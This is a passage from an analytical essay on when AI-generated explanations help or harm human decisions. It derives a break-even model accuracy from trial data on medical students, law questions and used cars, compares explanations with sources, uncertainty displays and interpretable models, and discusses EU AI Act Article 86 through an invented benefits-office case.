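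Some people in this trial also saw how the model had judged the photographs and the specifications separately. When the two judgements agreed, displaying them raised the share of right verdicts that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong verdicts they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the judgements disagreed, displaying them had almost no effect on what people did. The researchers had selected the listings so that the model was right equally often in both cases, so agreement was no reason to trust the verdict more. The two judgements also came from two runs of the same model rather than from two independent appraisers.

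A narrower version of the checking account could still fit these results. Explanations might help people catch errors when, as with the highlighted route through a maze, checking is easier than solving the problem and the result of the check bears directly on the answer. In a law question, confirming that the passage doesn't support an answer usually rules that answer out. By contrast, a buyer can confirm from a photograph that a car's paintwork is in good condition, but the car may still be overpriced.

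Even this version doesn't fit well with Bansal and colleagues' trial, in which readers could also compare the arguments with the passage. A direct test would use the same questions and model throughout, but give some people reasons for the chosen answer and others a reason for or against every answer. Until someone runs that test, readers' ability to check an explanation is a good reason to try it in a new use, but doesn't reliably predict that it will work.

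### The break-even accuracy

A hospital that can't yet run a new trial can still ask how accurate the model would have to be for an explanation to help. Suppose that adding the explanation to the prediction raises people's accuracy by $g$ points on cases where the model is right, and lowers it by $h$ points on cases where the model is wrong. If the model is right in a share $q$ of cases, the average change is

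$$\Delta = q\,g - (1 - q)\,h$$

which is positive when $q\,(g + h) > h$, or

$$q > \frac{h}{g + h}$$

If the explanation helps and harms by equal amounts, it improves decisions overall only when the model is right more than half the time. The break-even point for the lay people judging moles in Xu and colleagues' trial was 58%. For the used cars, $g$ is 4.7 and $h$ is 2.3, which gives 33%, although the uncertainty about $h$ makes this figure very rough. On the law questions, people did better with the explanation even when the model was wrong, so $h$ is negative and the explanation would help at any accuracy.

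At the other extreme, an explanation with no benefit when the model is right can never help. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found nearly this pattern in 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. A trial of that size could have missed a modest benefit, so the true value of $g$ may not be zero.

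### Choosing medicines with GPT-4o

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured both quantities with 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in China. Each student saw 15 cases from a bank of exam questions, each with five possible treatments. In one case, a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack needed a drug to lower his blood fats. Students divided 100 percentage points among the five treatments, saw GPT-4o's advice with or without its reasoning, and then divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded them for reporting their real beliefs.

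GPT-4o was right on about 73% of the cases. "Accuracy" in this trial means the average probability that students put on the right treatment. When the advice was right, explanations raised it from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When the advice was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. The net effect was $0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9$, or a gain of 3.3 points, and the break-even accuracy is

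$$\frac{4.9}{6.3 + 4.9} \approx 44\%$$

These figures come from the December 2025 version. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated version of the same study, report a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would put the break-even point at 52%. (That version also states a net gain of 3.2 points, but its own figures give about 1.9.)

The threshold also depended on how the model presented its advice. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the model's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. The estimated loss from explanations was larger with the probabilities (6.6 points) than with a single recommendation (3.1 points), although Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to make students more cautious about a wrong explanation. The table shows the formula's projections of the effect of explanations, in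 points, at other levels of accuracy.

| Share of cases where the model is right | All students | Single recommendation | Two choices with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +5.2 | +5.6 | +4.7 |
| 73% (as in the trial) | +3.3 | +4.0 | +2.6 |
| 50% | +0.7 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| 30% | −1.5 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| Break-even accuracy | 44% | 32% | 52% |

Suppose a hospital introduces the assistant for common prescriptions and its doctors then start using it for rare diseases, where it is right 30% of the time. If everything else stays the same, an explanation that used to add 3.3 points now subtracts 1.5. The hospital might not notice the change if it looks only at average accuracy. An assistant that is right on 30% of the rare cases and 84% of the rest is still right about 73% of the time if one case in five is rare.

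### When the gain and the loss change too

The projection assumes that $g$ and $h$ stay fixed when the use changes. Khanna and colleagues make a similar assumption when they apply results from 257 students to 500 million diagnoses worldwide and estimate that requiring explanations everywhere would be worth $1.82 billion a year. Their own data give a strong reason to doubt that assumption, because the effect of an explanation depended heavily on whether the student had chosen correctly before getting any advice.

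| Student's first choice | Gain when the model was right | Loss when the model was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 points | 14.4 points | 96% |
| Wrong | 13.9 points | 1.3 points | 9% |

A student who already has the right answer gains almost nothing from reading a good argument for it, but she may abandon it after reading a good argument for a different answer. A student who starts with a wrong answer risks little by reading either argument.

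Now suppose more experienced doctors use the same model on a task where their first choice is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is right. If they react to explanations as the two groups of students did, the gain and the loss become

$$g = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 13.9 \approx 3.3, \qquad h = 0.8 \times 14.4 + 0.2 \times 1.3 \approx 11.8$$

and the break-even point rises to 78%. The model is right 73% of the time, exactly as before, but the explanations now lower accuracy by 0.8 points. Nothing about the model or its text has changed. Experienced doctors may well hold on to a correct diagnosis more firmly than students do, in which case $h$ would be smaller, but that is something the hospital would have to measure.

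The size of $h$ also depends on the type of error. If the model mostly makes blunders that an explanation exposes, such as reading the wrong patient's age, $h$ could be small or even negative. If it mostly makes plausible mistakes, its explanations will sound as convincing as when it is right. Khanna and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's explanations are equally persuasive whether its answer is right or wrong, because it writes them from what it has observed, without access to the truth. Their model of belief updating assumes this, and the students' behaviour is consistent with it. But wrong answers may be harder to explain convincingly in some tasks than in others, so explanations that are equally persuasive in choosing medicines may not be in law or accounting.

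People may also adapt once they have seen the model fail often. The students in this trial could not adapt across uses, because the model's accuracy was the same for all of them. In a new use with frequent errors and quick feedback, doctors might learn to discount the explanations, which would reduce both $g$ and $h$. If feedback were slow, they would probably keep their old habits.

### Wrong advice without an explanation

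Wrong advice misled students even without an explanation, and explanations made this worse. Students whose first choice was right ended up putting only 35.7% on the right treatment after wrong advice without an explanation, and 21.3% after wrong advice with one. Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to believe GPT-4o was to change her mind as much as these students did. When the advice was right, this implied accuracy was 83.9% without explanations and 88.2% with them. GPT-4o's actual accuracy was 73%, so most of the excess trust was present even without explanations.

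*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. The study concerns advice rather than explanations, so it can't supply a value for $g$ or $h$, but it points to a loss that the break-even formula can miss. A doctor who would have said "I don't know" and referred the patient may instead adopt the model's wrong diagnosis. A trial that counts only right answers would score both responses as zero and record no harm.

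A hospital can correct for this by scoring the outcomes separately. For example, it could give 1 point for a right diagnosis, 0 for a referral and −1 for a wrong diagnosis, and measure $g$ and $h$ on that scale. Suppose an explanation of a wrong prediction turns ten referrals in every hundred cases into wrong diagnoses. Accuracy doesn't change, but $h$ goes up by 10 on the new scale. With the values from the medicines trial, that alone would move the break-even point from 44% to

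$$\frac{14.9}{6.3 + 14.9} \approx 70\%$$

Whether explanations really reduce referrals in this way is unknown, and none of the trials with radiologists, law questions or used cars reported it.

### Measuring the new use

Of the three quantities in the formula, $q$ is the easiest to measure again because it doesn't require recruiting doctors. The hospital can run the model on past cases from the new task and compare its answers with the known outcomes. If the model is right on 120 of 200 cases, its true accuracy is probably between 53% and 67%.

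That is above the 44% break-even point from the medicines trial, but the break-even point is uncertain too. The 95% interval is 4.9 to 7.7 points for the students' gain and 1.8 to 8.0 points for their loss. The largest gain and smallest loss in those intervals give a break-even point of 19%, while the smallest gain and largest loss give 62%. A model with an accuracy of 60% could therefore be above or below the break-even point, even before the hospital allows for different doctors or a different kind of text.

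The next easiest step is to have a few doctors answer the new cases without any AI. The students scored 61.7% on similar questions before seeing any advice. If the doctors' accuracy is close to that, the students' results are at least a plausible starting point. If the doctors are right far more often, particularly on the cases the model gets wrong, the AI could lead them to change more correct answers to wrong ones. The hospital should then measure $g$ and $h$ with its own staff before adding explanations.

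## Choosing what to give people alongside or instead of an explanation

Reading an explanation takes time that a doctor could spend on something else, such as reading the documents behind a prediction. Before adding explanations, a hospital should therefore compare them with other kinds of help it could offer.

### Probabilities, and letting the model decide

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often its predictions are right, so that predictions given an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested whether calibrated probabilities help people make better decisions. They gave 445 people 40 descriptions each and asked them to make a judgment about each one, such as whether a pupil had passed a course. People worked alone, with a classifier's prediction,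 or with the prediction and a display of its uncertainty.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded the classifier's probability $p_i$ for each copy. They then compared these with the true answer $y$, coded 1 or 0, using the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y - p_i)^2$$

A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

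People were more accurate with the uncertainty display than with the prediction alone, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and they took no longer to decide. In a second experiment with 600 people, four different displays worked about equally well. The researchers used the true answers to make sure the probabilities were good, and they warn that their method isn't meant for real use. The trial had no arm with explanations, so it can't show whether uncertainty displays help more than explanations do.

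Probabilities can mislead people when they don't reflect how often a model is right. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a language model's verdicts on eight claims, with a certainty percentage for each. By design, high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than the rest. People still followed 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts, compared with 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

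Someone therefore has to check the calibration again for each new use, which takes many cases. If a hospital divides 200 test cases evenly into five confidence bands, each band has only 40. An observed accuracy of 80% in one band would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, an organisation can also let the model decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people. Suppose the model is confident about 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 96% of those right, while staff get 75% of the other 400 right. That makes 876 correct decisions, compared with 820 if staff decide every case with the model's help and are right 82% of the time. But the cases left for staff are usually the hard ones. If staff get only 60% of them right, the total falls to 816, slightly below the 820 they would get by deciding every case with the model's help.

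Marusich and colleagues' results give some support to this division of labour, because only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty display were more accurate than the classifier. The main drawback of dividing the work this way is that nobody reviews the model's 24 confident mistakes in this example.

### Sources and accounts of uncertainty

Links to sources let people check an answer for themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Each person saw a fictional model's answers, half of which were wrong. The first two columns show people's accuracy in the trial, and the other two show their overall accuracy with models of different quality, projected from those figures.

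| Shown with the answer | Model right | Model wrong | Overall, if the model is right 50% of the time | Overall, if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations made them more likely to accept any answer. On these figures, sources alone are best for a model that is often wrong, and sources with explanations are best for a reliable one. This assumes that people would treat a reliable model's answers the same way.

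Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though people who open sources may be more careful anyway. The sources in this trial were real and relevant, but those that chatbots supply sometimes aren't. People with sources also spent about half a minute longer on questions where the model was wrong.

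Contradictions also make people more cautious. In one explanation, the model claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so this is weak evidence, but software that points out contradictions would be worth testing.

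In Warren and colleagues' trial, the documents opened inside the task window, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. Easy access probably helped, but the task was also different, since participants had to choose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

That trial also tested explanations of the model's uncertainty. One group read reasons for each verdict, another read what had made the model more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The uncertainty explanation listed one passage that had made the model more certain that this was false and two that had made it less certain.

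People followed the model's wrong verdicts 32.1% of the time with explanations of uncertainty, 39.5% with reasons for the verdict and 35.5% with neither. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people followed the model, but with about 70 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. People who got either type of explanation checked less. They opened all the documents 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% for people who got neither. Every group saw the verdict, so the effect of replacing it with an explanation of the uncertainty is still unknown.

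### Asking people to answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. People either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time and always gave an explanation.

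When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with designs that made them stop and think, and 64% of the time when it appeared immediately. In those cases, they found the right ingredient 27% of the time with these designs and 8% with immediate suggestions, while people without AI found it 49% of the time. Accuracy over all meals was nearly the same, at 57% with these designs and 56% with immediate suggestions. These figures imply that people who had to stop and think did about 5 points worse when the AI was right.

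The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that answering first is best. People also found the designs more complex. Such designs make the most sense where accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Engaging people in conversation can lead them to check an assistant's recommendations less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to make everyday choices, such as picking a flat, with an assistant's help. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. They were more satisfied than the others, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement.

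### Testing the model or replacing it

An organisation can also test the model on cases from the new use. If two people take ten minutes each to establish the right answer to a case, 400 cases take about 133 hours, much less time than a large trial would take. The organisation has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or somebody changes the prompt. The test shows how often the model is wrong, but not which of its later outputs are wrong. If a single output looks doubtful, staff can change a fact in the input and run the model again.

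If the task is narrow and permanent, a simpler model may remove the need for a separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin made this case in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Her central argument is that an explanation that matched a complicated model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader doesn't know which.

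Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, using only age, sex and number of previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system whose workings are secret. People may well object to using sex as a factor, but they can see how the rules use it and argue about it.

One reply is that rules like these suit tables of meaningful facts better than photographs or letters. Rudin points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but building them takes expertise. Another reply is that people don't necessarily make better use of a readable model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that when people could see how a simple model for pricing flats worked, they predicted its outputs more easily but were worse at correcting its large mistakes. A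 readable model still gives auditors and applicants something definite to examine, even if it doesn't help the person making the decision.

### Explanations for other purposes

Someone who contests a decision needs reasons specific enough to dispute. If the office tells her it assumed an income of £2,400 a month, she can send in payslips showing £1,400. The relevant measure is how many wrong decisions people overturn, which a trial of caseworkers' accuracy doesn't capture.

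Assigning responsibility requires a record of what happened, including which version of the model ran, what the employee saw, and whether she had the time and authority to overrule the model. An explanation of the model's reasons contains none of this. For debugging, explanations can be useful even if they are often wrong, because developers can test what each one suggests. The question-mark feature that Smith and colleagues noticed in their data was valuable because it led them to a flaw they could confirm and fix.

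Many people hope that explanations will also reveal discrimination. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Two models gave identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes. One group saw highlights showing that its model relied on gendered words, another saw highlights showing that its model relied on words relevant to the job, and a third saw no highlights.

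People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode more of the stereotyped recommendations, whether these were right or wrong, and the gap in error rates between men and women narrowed. The gap widened when job-related words were highlighted. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model when the highlights concerned gender, but that these decisions were no more accurate.

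Error rates can become more equal in this way without anyone getting better at spotting errors. Suppose people change 20 women's labels from teacher to professor, and 10 of the women really are professors. Then 10 fewer female professors are labelled as teachers, 10 more female teachers are labelled as professors, and accuracy stays the same.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations designed to draw attention to racial bias in an AI's parole recommendations slightly improved people's decisions and helped to suppress bias. Telling people about a bias directly may work better than leaving them to infer it from an explanation that highlights words. An auditor can look for discrimination without either kind of explanation by comparing error rates between groups and rerunning cases with only a person's race or sex changed.

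People may also have reasons not to look at an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation.

Participants could choose whether to see the prediction and the explanation. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study. Those whose bonus depended on repayment sought out predictions but were 8.8 percentage points (19.5%) more likely than the fixed-bonus group to avoid explanations. These figures imply that about 45% of the fixed-bonus group avoided explanations.

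The effect faded when Chan framed the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, so participants were probably avoiding an uncomfortable fact rather than the effort of reading. A lender that wants to catch discrimination should therefore give the job to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the loans. In a secondary experiment, participants also undervalued explanations that added to their private information and improved their accuracy, so an explanation that staff ignore may still be useful.

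### What Article 86 requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people the right to have certain decisions explained by the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system, rather than by the company that built it. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. It applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

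The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Data protection law gives a related right to people subject to automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a credit check, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such people can ask for the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

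The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed chapter. A cautious deployer would prepare now to answer requests and treat December 2027 as the latest start date.

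An explanation can fulfil the duty in Article 86 without improving the decision, because the affected person receives it after the decision is made. It may help her get a mistake corrected, but the caseworker may never see it. Article 86 does not require the deployer to show caseworkers a paragraph of reasons, and doing so could make them follow wrong outputs more often. Copying such a paragraph into the letter to the affected person is also risky, because it may misstate what influenced the output.

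### A benefits office and its appeals

In an invented case, a benefits office receives more appeals than it can read promptly. It uses a general-purpose chatbot to label each one urgent or ordinary, and a caseworker then confirms or changes the label. An appeal is urgent if the person is likely to go without housing, food or medicine before the office would reach the appeal in the ordinary queue. The office decides that missing an urgent appeal is five times as bad as fast-tracking an ordinary one.

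The first test should involve no explanations. The office runs the chatbot on 400 closed appeals, and two senior caseworkers use what happened later to determine which were urgent. The office compares the chatbot with a checklist of three questions: whether payments have stopped, whether there is an eviction notice, and whether anyone in the household is ill. To measure harm, it counts five points for each urgent appeal missed and one for each ordinary appeal fast-tracked.

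| | Urgent appeals missed, of 100 | Ordinary appeals fast-tracked, of 300 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 30 | 60 | 210 |
| Chatbot | 20 | 45 | 145 |

If the checklist had done as well as the chatbot, the office should have used the checklist, and nobody would have needed the chatbot's reasons. The office should also check who wrote the appeals the chatbot missed. If 12 of those 20 were among the 30 urgent appeals from people with limited English, the chatbot missed 40% of that group's urgent appeals but 11% of everyone else's. The office should fix that disparity before going further.

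The chatbot is right on 335 of the 400 appeals, or 84%. That is above the break-even point in most of the earlier examples, so a trial with caseworkers is worthwhile. The office randomly assigns caseworkers to see the label alone, the label with relevant passages quoted from the letter, or the label with both the passages and written reasons. Caseworkers can check the passages quickly, which makes them a fair baseline for judging the written reasons.

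Before the trial, the office estimates that reading the reasons delays other appeals, causing 20 units of harm per 400 appeals. It will show the reasons if the whole 95% interval for the reduction in harm is above 20, and rule them out if the whole interval is below 20. If the interval includes 20, the office will leave the reasons out until it has more data. The table shows possible results for 400 appeals.

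| Errors by caseworkers | Label and passages | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Missed urgent appeals, chatbot right (80 appeals) | 6 | 2 |
| Missed urgent appeals, chatbot wrong (20) | 11 | 17 |
| Fast-tracked ordinary appeals, chatbot right (255) | 10 | 5 |
| Fast-tracked ordinary appeals, chatbot wrong (45) | 30 | 33 |
| All errors | 57 | 57 |
| Harm | 125 | 133 |

Accuracy is the same in both groups, but showing the reasons increases harm by 8 units because caseworkers miss two more urgent appeals. If the 95% interval runs from an increase of 28 to a reduction of 12, the office should rule out showing the reasons. If the reasons instead reduced harm by 50 units, with an interval from 25 to 75, the office should show them.

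The office may still owe an explanation to a claimant who asks why her appeal had to wait. Whether Article 86 covers this kind of sorting is debatable, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people. Either way, the office can tell her that a chatbot labelled her appeal as ordinary, which passages the caseworker saw, who confirmed the label and how to challenge it. It can get all of this from its own records, without the chatbot's stated reasons.
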